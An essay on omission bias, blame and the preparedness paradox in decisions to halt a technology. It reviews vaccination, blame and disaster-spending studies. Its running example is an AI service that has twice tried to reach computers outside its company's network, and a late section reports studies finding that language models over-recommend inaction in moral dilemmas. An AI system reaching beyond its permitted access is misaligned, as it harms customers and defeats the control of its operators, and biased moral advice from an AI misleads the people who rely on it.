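# Blame, Omission Bias and the Preparedness Paradox in Decisions to Halt Technology

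## The two effects and the choice to halt

People in charge of a dangerous technology sometimes have to decide whether to stop it before anyone knows whether it will do harm. Suppose a company runs an AI service for several thousand business customers, and its engineers report that the system has twice tried to get into computers outside the company's network. They don't yet know whether this is a harmless fault or the start of something that would wreck the customers' records, and finding out will take a week. The service will keep running unless someone decides to switch it off. Switching it off for the week is certain to cost $1 million in lost sales, starting today. The damage, if it happens, would cost $100 million.

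Switching it off would be a halt, which means stopping or suspending a technology, or work on it, and accepting a known loss to avoid an uncertain harm. Two effects may lead the head of the company to halt too late. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting, and a precaution that works leaves little sign that it was needed. These effects do not show that leaders should halt more often, because many alarms are false and in some settings fear of blame pushes leaders towards halting.

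### Omission bias, blame asymmetry and outcome bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting, or to choose accordingly. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who faces the stronger Ivan in a final. John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper and that Ivan is allergic to it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing, though he knows he could stop him by speaking up. John's intention and Ivan's stomach ache are the same in both endings, but subjects across the experiments often rated the harmful omission as less immoral. These subjects tended to think that omissions do not cause outcomes.

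Several habits of thought may contribute to omission bias. When an omission does harm, some other cause usually stands out. People also treat doing nothing as the point of comparison, so harm from acting feels like a loss and harm from not acting feels like a missed gain. Losses weigh more than missed gains. Both habits would favour the head of the AI company who waits. If the records are lost, the system is the obvious culprit, and the loss would have happened even if the boss had been away. If the boss halts the system and the company loses a million, the boss's decision is the clear cause.

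The distinction between acts and omissions often makes sense. Spranca and colleagues grant that a person who fails to act may not have known about the harm, and that acting usually takes more effort and so shows a firmer intention. They speak of bias only where knowledge and intention are equal, as they are for a leader who has read the engineers' report and weighed both options. Some moral philosophers, including Frances Kamm, defend the distinction itself. The psychologists reply that such defences rest on intuitions about particular cases, and that philosophers' intuitions may carry the same bias. The dispute is still open, though it matters less for a company head whose job is to limit damage than for a theory of personal guilt.

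Blame asymmetry is a leader's expectation that costly action and harmful inaction will be blamed differently, out of proportion to the harms they cause. A leader with no omission bias may still delay because shareholders or voters have it. Fear of blame can also come from memories of an earlier false alarm. *Public Health's Single Biggest COVID-19 Risk Communication Failure*, an essay from August 2020, argues that health professionals who had warned aggressively about bird flu were afraid of looking alarmist if COVID-19 turned out mild. In Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok counts fear of blame among the ordinary political incentives that made a poor pandemic response predictable, whoever was in office.

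The blame a leader gets also depends on luck. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decider knew at the time. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 undergraduates rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation that would raise a patient's life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of those who have it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded, and rated the same decision −0.05 when the patient died.

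The sample of 20 was tiny, but the finding has been replicated. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version, and found gaps of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

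Hindsight bias, a separate error, leads people who know that something happened to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey ruled it out by telling participants the odds. In a real dispute over a halt, nobody can state the odds so precisely, and hindsight bias can add to outcome bias. But it isn't always wrong to consider results, because a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when outsiders don't know what the leader knew.

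### The preparedness paradox and Rose's prevention paradox

In the preparedness paradox, a precaution that prevented harm looks unnecessary afterwards because the harm did not occur. The paradox differs from omission bias because it can arise without any special dislike of acting. It also differs from outcome bias, which is giving too much weight to a result, because people caught in the paradox misread what the decision achieved. They may be willing to reward success when they recognise it.

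Tabarrok argues in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. He asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have got for avoiding the iceberg. He also mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an example of exaggeration, when one reason the disaster didn't happen was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. Tabarrok adds that losing credit reduces trust, which makes the next precaution harder to impose. In support he cites the UK COVID Inquiry's finding that British planners had concentrated on coping with a disease instead of preventing its spread. That fits his account, but planners who thought a pandemic unstoppable would have written the same plans.

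The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than this meaning. The American general Omar Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee in July 1949 to describe a budget dilemma in which heavy military spending could bankrupt the country, but the Army had to be ready. In a 2017 survey, the consultancy Roland Berger used it to describe aerospace and defence executives who felt best prepared for events they could do nothing about.

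COVID-19 brought the current sense into wide use. In March 2020 the American broadcaster Chris Hayes passed on a doctor's phrase, the "paradox of preparation", meaning that measures taken early enough must look like overreactions at the time. Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, defined the preparedness paradox in today's sense in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), and gave the Year 2000 computer repairs as the best example. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The preparedness response paradox of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the similar term "preparedness-response paradox" differently, to refer to countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands that ranked as well prepared but still reported surprisingly many deaths.

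The prevention paradox, which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981, causes more confusion. It concerns who benefits from prevention. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, from Cambridge Public Health, explains that a policy can be excellent for a population and still make only a marginal difference to any one person in it. For example, nearly everyone who wears a seat belt would have arrived safely without it. The paradox arises because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In figures that Rose used, mothers under 30 had the lowest rate of births with Down's syndrome, 0.7 per thousand, but they had 78% of all babies and so about half of the cases.

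Rose's prevention paradox does not depend on ignorance. Even if drivers knew exactly how many deaths seat belts prevent, each driver's own gain would stay small. The same knowledge would eliminate the preparedness paradox, which is a mistake about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the other choice been made. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the public unenthusiastic about prevention. *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*, an opinion piece published in Maclean's early in the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that leaders get no credit for the harm they avert and take the blame for the warning and the expense. It is describing the preparedness paradox, though its title uses a name very close to Rose's.

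### Four outcomes, two of which look alike

The head of the AI company can halt or continue, and a disaster either is or is not on its way.

| | A disaster was coming | No disaster was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | The company loses $1 million and prevents $100 million of damage. Observers see a cost, then calm. | The company loses $1 million and prevents nothing. Observers see a cost, then calm. |
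| **Continue** | The customers suffer $100 million of damage. Observers see a disaster. | The company loses nothing. Observers see an ordinary week. |

The two results of halting look the same from outside, unlike the two results of continuing. A halt that was needless because no disaster was coming ends in the same calm as one that saved $100 million. An investigation might tell them apart, for instance if the engineers use the week to establish what the system was trying to do. But inquiries usually follow failures, as Baron and Hershey remark, and a quiet week gives people little reason to start one. A leader who halted on a whim can therefore claim to have averted a catastrophe without anyone being able to prove otherwise.

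People judge a decision partly by how the rejected option turned out, when they learn this. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with monetary gambles, subjects judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly than when it turned out well. After a halt, observers usually don't know what would have happened if the technology had continued.

The table leaves out timing. A leader who continues, sees the first damage and then switches the system off has halted late, after harm that an earlier halt could have prevented. A late halt rarely looks needless, because by then everyone has seen the danger.

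### The harm threshold and the blame threshold

A simple model illustrates how far blame can pull a leader away from the less harmful choice. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose a halt costs C and prevents a harm H that would otherwise occur with probability p. The expected harm from continuing is pH, so halting does less harm whenever p is above C/H, the harm threshold. If C is $1 million and H is $100 million, the threshold is 1%, and the company should switch the service off if the engineers think the chance of disaster is higher than that.

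Now suppose that the leader cares only about blame. Observers cannot tell a halt that prevented a disaster from a needless one, so any halt that isn't followed by a disaster brings the same blame, A. Continuing brings blame B if the disaster happens and none otherwise, so its expected blame is pB. Halting brings less expected blame than continuing only when p is above A/B, the blame threshold. If A = 1 and B = 5, the threshold is 20%.

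When the probability of harm is between 1% and 20%, halting minimizes expected harm, but continuing minimizes the leader's expected blame. At 10%, the expected damage from continuing is $10 million, while halting costs $1 million. The leader continues because they expect half a unit of blame for continuing and one unit for halting.

Observers in this example blame the leader five times as much for the disaster as for the halt, but the disaster is a hundred times as bad, so the leader still waits too long. This happens whenever the ratio of blame, B/A, is smaller than the ratio of harm, H/C. If B were 500, the blame threshold would drop to 0.2% and the leader would halt on alarms too weak to justify halting.

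The preparedness paradox enters the model through the assumption that every halt followed by calm earns blame. Suppose instead that people recognise a share r of the halts that really did prevent a disaster, and that each of these earns the leader credit K in place of blame A. The expected blame for halting falls to A − pr(A + K). Setting this equal to pB and solving for p gives a new blame threshold:

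A / (B + r(A + K))

If people recognise every successful halt but give no credit for it (r = 1, K = 0), the threshold is still about 17%. Recognition alone lowers it so little because at low probabilities most halts are needless, and people still blame the leader for those. If people recognise every successful halt and also give credit of K = 10, the threshold falls to about 6%. If they give the same credit but recognise only one successful halt in ten, it is about 16%.

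It is uncertain how much credit a recognised halt would earn. Spranca and colleagues did not find that people give more praise for good results from acting than from not acting. In Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), the preference for omissions shrank or reversed when the result was the better of two, so acting may still earn some extra credit.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that halts always work and that observers ignore how strong the evidence was, which is an extreme form of outcome bias. Observers who judged by the evidence would blame a leader for halting below the harm threshold and for failing to halt above it, so a leader who feared only blame would do what limits harm.

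### Why the default matters

The default is what happens if nobody decides anything. A service that is already running will keep running by default, so omission bias counts against halting it. When a product needs approval before use, the default is that nobody uses it. Approving it is the act, so the same bias favours withholding it. If an official approves a medicine that kills people, the deaths result from something the official did, and the victims can be identified. Taking another year to approve a good medicine is an omission, and few families could show that the delay caused a death.

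Tabarrok makes this second complaint too, in an interview with the Niskanen Center (2022) about how deep-seated risk aversion at the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of medicines, led to deaths during the pandemic. The complaint is consistent with his prophet's paradox, which explains why governments take too few precautions, because blame depends on which choice is the default. An approval rule makes holding back the default. In the model, this lowers A, the blame for holding back, and raises B, the blame for a disaster after going ahead. With A = 0.5 and B = 100, the blame threshold is 0.5%, half the harm threshold, so officials block some products that would do more good than harm.

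The preparedness paradox does not reverse when the default does. A regulator who keeps a deadly drug off the market gets little thanks, because nobody sees the deaths that did not happen. But the default affects how visible the losses are. Patients who go without a useful drug are hard to identify, whereas a company that switches off a running service can count the customers it loses.

Defaults depend on custom as well as on who moves first. Baron and Ritov's *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* reviews research suggesting that some apparent omission bias is a preference for whatever is normal, and that people sometimes show the opposite bias, toward action. If the AI company had a standing rule to turn the service off after such a report unless a manager signed for it to stay on, keeping it on would be the act that needed defending.

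## Vaccination experiments on harm from acting and from not acting

The head of the AI company has to compare lost sales with wrecked records, which are different kinds of harm. Psychologists who study omission bias have often used vaccines instead, because if a vaccine occasionally kills, people can die whether or not they are vaccinated. The psychologists can then ask how many deaths from vaccination people will accept to prevent a larger number from the disease.

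### The 1990 vaccination problem

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron set out the standard version of the problem in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). Their subjects imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would completely prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. The subjects considered vaccine death rates between 0 and 10 in 10,000 and gave the highest rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

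A parent who cared only about the child's chance of survival would accept any death rate from the vaccine below 10. Baron and Ritov recalled in 1994 that most subjects stopped well below 9. The average limit among these subjects was about 5, half the risk of the disease. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine, but the 1994 account does not include their number.

Vaccinating resembles halting because both accept some harm to avoid another harm that is uncertain. A subject who sets a limit of 5 counts one death from the vaccine as heavily as two from the flu. If the head of the AI company counted the harm from a halt double, they would switch the service off when the chance of disaster passed 2%, instead of at the harm threshold of 1%, and some halts would come late. Someone who refused all risk from halting, as some subjects did with the vaccine, would never halt.

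Ritov and Baron also found that missing information made people more reluctant to vaccinate. In one version, some children belonged to a "risk group" that the vaccine was more likely to kill, and no test could identify them. The overall death rate was the same as before, so this should not have changed a parent's choice, but fewer people were willing to vaccinate. The uncertainty in that version was about the harm from acting, so the experiment gives little guidance on the AI company's case, where the uncertainty is mostly about the harm from continuing.

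Answers about an imaginary epidemic may be a poor guide to what parents do. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) therefore asked about a real vaccine, the one against pertussis (whooping cough). They posted 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and 103 people replied. Of these, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. The questionnaire included problems much like the one from 1990. KVNF (2015), an American public radio station, described one in which flu will kill 10 in 10,000 children under three and the vaccine will kill 5.

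The parents who refused were more likely to think that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice. That belief could explain a refusal without any omission bias. But when Asch and colleagues controlled for these beliefs, the refusers still showed more omission bias on the test items (p = 0.004). The sample was small and unusual. Readers of such a magazine had probably thought about the vaccine more than most parents, and nearly half of them did not reply. Parents who had already refused might also have answered the test items in a way that justified the refusal. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, cite a later study that avoided this last problem by measuring the bias before recording behaviour, and it still found the link.

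### How well the effect has held up

The best replication concerns moral judgment, not vaccines. In the preregistered study *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the story of the tennis player and the cayenne pepper with 313 Americans recruited online. They added a second story from the original 1991 work, in which a woman sees a road accident and wants to protect the neighbour who caused it. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing.

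Spranca and colleagues showed each subject all the endings side by side. Critics suspected that the effect depended on this, because subjects who could compare the endings could tell which difference the experimenter cared about. Jamison and colleagues gave each person only one ending per story. This is also closer to public life, where people judge what a leader did without seeing the same leader do the opposite.

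Participants still rated the harmful act as more immoral than the harmful omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. They also awarded the victim more compensation after an act, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations. A gap of 0.45 is moderate. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the act would be harsher than a random rating of the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

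Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in a preregistered meta-analysis. The average effect was again 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 (barely noticeable) to 0.77 (large). Some of their tests suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and others did not. The effect remained after most corrections for missing studies.

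The studies also disagreed with each other far more than chance would explain. In a poster presenting a preliminary version of the analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung and colleagues estimated that 94.3% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) came from real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. A few studies found almost no omission bias, or the reverse. The poster's average was 0.80, well above the figure published two years later, so the average seems to depend a good deal on how analysts assemble and adjust the studies. It makes little sense to treat 0.45 as a constant of human psychology that applies to any given decision.

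In the meta-analysis, the effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. This matters for leaders because people may condemn someone else's harmful act more readily than they avoid such acts themselves. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, a 2012 study, compared acts with omissions across a wide range of conduct. Participants rated the wrongness of injuring someone at about 20 on average, and the matching omission at about 12. Littering, cheating and flag-burning produced smaller gaps in the same direction, while the gap for marijuana was too small to rule out chance.

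### The dispute over vaccination

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, accept that some parents refuse vaccines but doubt that omission bias explains much of this refusal. They gave vaccination problems to 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults. When the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate, whereas people with a general preference for inaction should have declined.

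Connolly and Reb blame the method for the earlier results. Subjects asked to name the highest acceptable death rate have to weigh tiny probabilities against each other, which few people do well. In two further experiments, Connolly and Reb identified problems with such measures that could make a group look opposed to vaccination when most of its members were not. They also asked more simply whether the same symptoms are worse when a vaccine causes them than when the disease does. According to Jiménez and colleagues, 60% of participants rated the two as equally serious and only 8% thought the vaccine's side effects were worse.

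Connolly and Reb also object that avoiding action may not be a bias. In their data, people's intentions depended on the regret they expected to feel if things went badly. Some expected to regret vaccinating and others not vaccinating, so the wish to avoid regret made some less inclined to vaccinate and others more inclined. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice.

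Jiménez and colleagues tested whether omission bias might help anti-vaccine stories spread. They asked 202 women to imagine having a one-year-old child who was ill, either from a vaccine or from the disease it prevents. The women rated the severity of each symptom on a list and then, without warning, had to recall the list. Those who imagined a vaccine reaction did not rate the symptoms as more severe or remember them better. This counts against one account of how vaccine fears spread. It is weaker evidence about choice or blame, because a person can think a fever is equally bad whatever its cause and still refuse to cause it.

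In 2004, Baron and Ritov replied to Connolly and Reb and other critics with new data that addressed some of the criticisms of method. They found omission bias again, and the preference for whatever is normal was too small to explain it. Subjects differed, but Baron and Ritov argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it.

That answer works well for vaccines, since an outbreak needs only a minority of unprotected children. It works less well for a halt, which usually depends on one person or a small group who may not belong to the reluctant minority. It is more convincing when the leader's audience matters, because a minority of angry shareholders or voters can be enough to end a career. Critics of the vaccination studies have shown that a majority need not be reluctant, and that the method can exaggerate how many people are. They have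 not explained away the gap in moral judgment that Jamison and colleagues found in a study where participants did not have to handle probabilities.

### Why acts seem worse

Baron and Ritov's 2004 data suggest that people object mainly to causing harm directly, and that whether the person moves or keeps still matters less. Jamison and colleagues similarly found that participants saw a somewhat closer causal link between the person and the harm after an act than after an omission, by 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. Participants also thought the person who acted had intended the harm more, by 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the accident story. Part of the harsher judgment may therefore be a sensible inference about intent rather than a bias, and the experiment cannot cleanly separate the two.

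Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, explains part of the reluctance to vaccinate if parents count vaccine deaths as losses and prevented flu deaths as gains. Omission bias fell sharply when Ritov and Baron tested a version in which the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu, even though the risks to the parent's own child were unchanged. However, loss aversion does not easily explain why some subjects refused any risk from the vaccine, because they would have to give the prevented deaths no weight at all.

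The evidence on regret is less consistent. In an experiment that Baron and Ritov reported in 1994, 62 Israeli students compared two investors who had made the same profit and had each missed a larger one. One had switched shares and the other had kept them. About two thirds of the students thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. When both had picked the better option, slightly more than half thought the one who had acted would feel better. But when Jamison and colleagues used moral stories, participants expected somewhat more regret after an omission than after an action. The characters in those stories wanted to do harm, so readers may have imagined them regretting a half-hearted attempt.

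Another experiment by Ritov and Baron, from 1992, separated the preference for inaction from the preference for the status quo. They told subjects that the status quo would change unless someone acted, and subjects tended to let it change. Other research found a preference for the status quo even when both choices required action, so the two preferences probably coexist. For an AI service already running, both favour leaving it on. If the service would shut down unless someone renewed it, the preference for inaction would favour letting it shut down, while the preference for the status quo would favour renewing it.

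These explanations all concern the thinking of the person deciding, but an old argument about hurricanes, which Baron and Ritov mention, also involves other people. Seeding a storm with chemicals might weaken it and reduce the total damage, but it might also move the damage elsewhere. In 1972 the analysts Howard, Matheson and North reported the case against seeding, which was that the altered storm would hurt different people and the officials who ordered the seeding would be responsible for that harm. Parents seem to reason similarly. In *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger omission bias expected to be more to blame if a vaccine harmed their child, and they gave vaccination a lower priority.

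### When people have to answer for their choice

If fear of blame contributes to omission bias, making people answer for their decisions could strengthen the bias. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) tested this in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* by asking subjects to decide whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether subjects felt accountable for their decisions.

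Subjects were more willing to accept a drug with smaller risks and larger benefits. They were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. If a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable subjects were also especially likely to put the decision off or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. Yet they reasoned about the problem in more complex ways. A leader who asks for another round of analysis may also be putting off a decision.

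The default in this experiment was to keep a new drug off the market, so delay favoured caution. Delay would not favour caution if a service were already running. Tetlock and Boettger thought that loss aversion and blame avoidance reinforce each other when a change would impose losses on identifiable people. Halting a running service imposes such losses on its customers. Tetlock and Boettger were also reluctant to call the behaviour irrational, because a choice that looks foolish when one counts lives can be sensible for someone who has to keep a job.

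Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed experiments in which accountability reduced bias, had no effect, or increased it. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability nearly always influences decisions, but not always for the better. According to Beck's (2017) summary of the research, it sometimes makes people defend their existing beliefs more stubbornly or adopt the views of whoever will judge them. A leader who expects to answer only to shareholders may therefore decide differently from one who also expects to face the victims.

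DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, used a game with real money to study blame and inaction. One player, the owner, received a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, a computer gave the taker 85 cents, left the owner with nothing, and removed the other 15 cents from the game. Both players then had less than if the taker had taken 90 cents. In half the games, a third player with no money at stake could then fine the taker up to 30 cents.

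The share of takers who let the clock run out was 28% without the threat of a fine and 51% with it. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the share rose from 21% to 49%. The strategy did reduce fines. In the first experiment, the third players fined takers an average of about 14 cents for running out the clock and about 21 cents for taking the 90 cents.

DeScioli and colleagues tested whether the takers wanted to appear inactive or just preferred the unusual payoff by running versions in which a taker could reach the same wasteful result only by choosing it. Few did so, and the threat of a fine made no reliable difference. The third players now punished that result more heavily than taking 90 cents. People were willing to pay 5 cents of their own and destroy another 10 of someone else's only when this let them look as if they had done nothing.

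The threat of a fine also did not make the takers kinder. In the second experiment, 32% of takers split the dollar evenly when they could not be fined, and 17% did when they could. Each experiment had fewer than a hundred takers, so this drop could be partly chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more punishment for bad outcomes makes people act to prevent them.

DeScioli and colleagues conclude that choosing omissions is a strategy rather than a bias. Training might correct a leader's faulty reasoning, but a leader who waits because waiting brings less blame is not mistaken about their own interests, and would change course only if the blame for waiting or acting changed.

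Bystanders judged taking the money more harshly than letting the clock run out, but victims judged the two about the same. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the third players rated letting the clock run out at 4.3 and taking the 90 cents at 5.5. The owners who had lost the money rated them at 4.4 and 4.6, too close to tell apart. If customers lose their records because an AI company kept its service running, they may blame the company as much as if it had wiped the records itself. A disaster that harmed most of a country would leave few bystanders to judge inaction more leniently. In the model, this would raise B, the blame for a disaster after continuing, and lower the blame threshold. A leader who expected only a limited accident would have less blame to fear from waiting.

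### Omission bias in language models

People increasingly ask language models for advice on moral decisions, and a model with an omission bias could pass it on to them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with human participants. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas where weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following moral rules, the models usually recommended inaction, and did so more often than people.

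A second study with 490 people found the same thing. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question about the same physical action could reverse the advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both tendencies in more realistic dilemmas too, but people did not.

Sensitivity to wording is a problem for this whole line of research. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. They concluded that some earlier findings about such judgments did not hold up.

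Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *OMIT the Action* by asking about each dilemma twice. In one example, a driver has hit a deer and a friend is ready to kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer and the question is whether the driver will stop them. A model that answers "no" both times recommends inaction in both versions, which leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it be killed in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and answering "yes" both times as action bias.

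They tested eight models on 218 pairs, chosen because simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed about them. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% to 55%, averaging about 30%. It averaged only about 17% on pairs drawn at random from the wider pool, so the 6% to 55% range applies to dilemmas that bring out the bias. Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones in the same family. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% in the small version to 11% in the large one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but the most action bias, at 23%. Its advice might push a leader towards halting a technology with as little basis in the facts as omission bias has.

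Having the model reason step by step before answering, or state a moral principle first, reduced omission bias on average. Having it give an answer and then argue against it, or imagine the reversed version of the dilemma, increased the bias. Lee and colleagues suspect that when a model has already leaned towards inaction, the extra reasoning produces justifications for it.

Cheung and colleagues' results reveal a weakness in the design. Inaction always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would score as biased towards omission. Most of the eight models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, were also well behind the best systems of late 2026. Lee and colleagues tested five frontier models, and the selected dilemmas again produced more omission bias than random ones. Newer systems therefore show the same pattern, but the rates for the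 older eight are a poor estimate of how often a current model would advise a leader to wait.

### From students and online panels to officials

Students and online volunteers are a reasonable stand-in for the people who will judge a leader, but a poorer one for leaders themselves, who have expertise, staff and usually more than 15 seconds to decide. Officials also have a duty to the people affected, which may matter a good deal. In a preliminary analysis, Yeung and colleagues found signs that omission bias is stronger when the person deciding has no clear responsibility for the potential victim, although the result depended on the statistical model. If this is right, the public should excuse a regulator's inaction less readily than a passer-by's, and the laboratory figures would overstate the effect for officials.

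Larger stakes could strengthen or weaken the effect of blame. DeScioli and colleagues argue that if people respond to punishment over a few cents, they should respond more when more is at stake. An official has more to lose from blame than a taker had from a 30-cent fine. But a disaster also does far more harm than the loss of an owner's dollar, and no experiment described here measured which increase would matter more to an official.

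The vaccination problem also differs from a halt because it compares deaths with deaths, while halting an AI service trades money for safety. People may forgive a leader much more readily for losing money than for killing someone with a vaccine. Tetlock and Boettger's study came closest to a regulator's work, but it tested whether people would accept a drug, with no company or patients to protest. Real regulators were in a similar position when they suspended COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

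In the dollar game, third players fined an act about one and a half times as much as an omission that left both players worse off, though the 30-cent limit may have reduced the difference. The reluctant subjects in the vaccination problem counted harm from acting about twice as heavily as harm from not acting. In the example of the AI company, either ratio would raise the leader's threshold for halting from 1% to no more than 2%, if blame were otherwise proportional to harm. The 20% blame threshold came from assuming that blame grows far more slowly than harm. Testing whether voters and shareholders respond so weakly to the size of a disaster would require evidence of their behaviour outside the laboratory.

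## Disaster spending in the United States and what voters reward

American presidential elections provide some of the evidence that laboratory experiments can't. A government can spend money before a natural disaster, for example on flood defences, or afterwards, on helping the victims. Spending beforehand resembles halting a technology because the loss is certain and the benefit is harm that does not happen. But taxpayers across the country share the cost of disaster prevention, whereas a halt usually hurts particular customers or workers. If voters give no credit even for cheap and effective prevention, a leader can expect little credit for a halt.

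### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They used the code assigned to each federal spending programme to separate relief from preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. They left out a large fire department grant programme that grew after the 11 September 2001 attacks, because most of that money was for dealing with terrorism.

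For each county, they added up the spending and the disaster damage in the three years before each election. They then tested whether the president's party did better where spending had risen, allowing for the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties and the national mood in each election year.

Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness was slightly below zero. A lack of data does not explain the missing gain well, because even the top of the 95% confidence interval for preparedness (0.07) is far below the estimate for relief (0.45) on the same scale.

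The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Excluding grants to fire departments, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election and 1 cent before the 2004 election.

These results look like the preparedness paradox, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters ignore preparedness because they cannot see what a disaster would have done without it. But another of their findings suggests that voters may simply reward money paid to them. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris, even though voters could see that a disaster had happened. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward prevention that paid them personally.

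Some other explanations did not fit the evidence. If voters ignored preparedness because its benefits arrive under a later president, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. They also rewarded large projects no more than small ones. Relief spending had a similar effect whether the researchers counted one year of it or three, so voters were not responding only to spending just before an election.

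The study did not measure news coverage or what voters knew. In an article for Good Authority early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Malhotra acknowledged that he and Healy had no direct evidence of why voters behaved this way, and that many may not have known about the spending. Preparedness cost between about 50 cents and $1.60 per person over three years, so few voters are likely to have noticed. Counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief, and if officials sent money where they already expected to gain votes, the figures would exaggerate relief's effect on the vote.

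### How much damage a dollar prevented

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness spending from later damage in counties that had received more of it. They found that spending 1% more over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

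The benefits of a levee last longer than that. The researchers assumed that such investments lose 6% of their value each year and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. On these assumptions, the saving in each four-year cycle is worth about two thirds of the saving in the previous one, and the total is about $15.

The margin of error on the 0.105% means this figure could be anywhere from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, which were probably the most urgent, so an extra dollar might prevent less damage. But even $3 would be a good return, and the damage figures cover only property and crops, so a government that wanted to limit losses would have spent more on preparedness.

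### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters seem interested only in disaster relief. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results cannot show what people want, because voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. In a second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, people again strongly preferred prevention.

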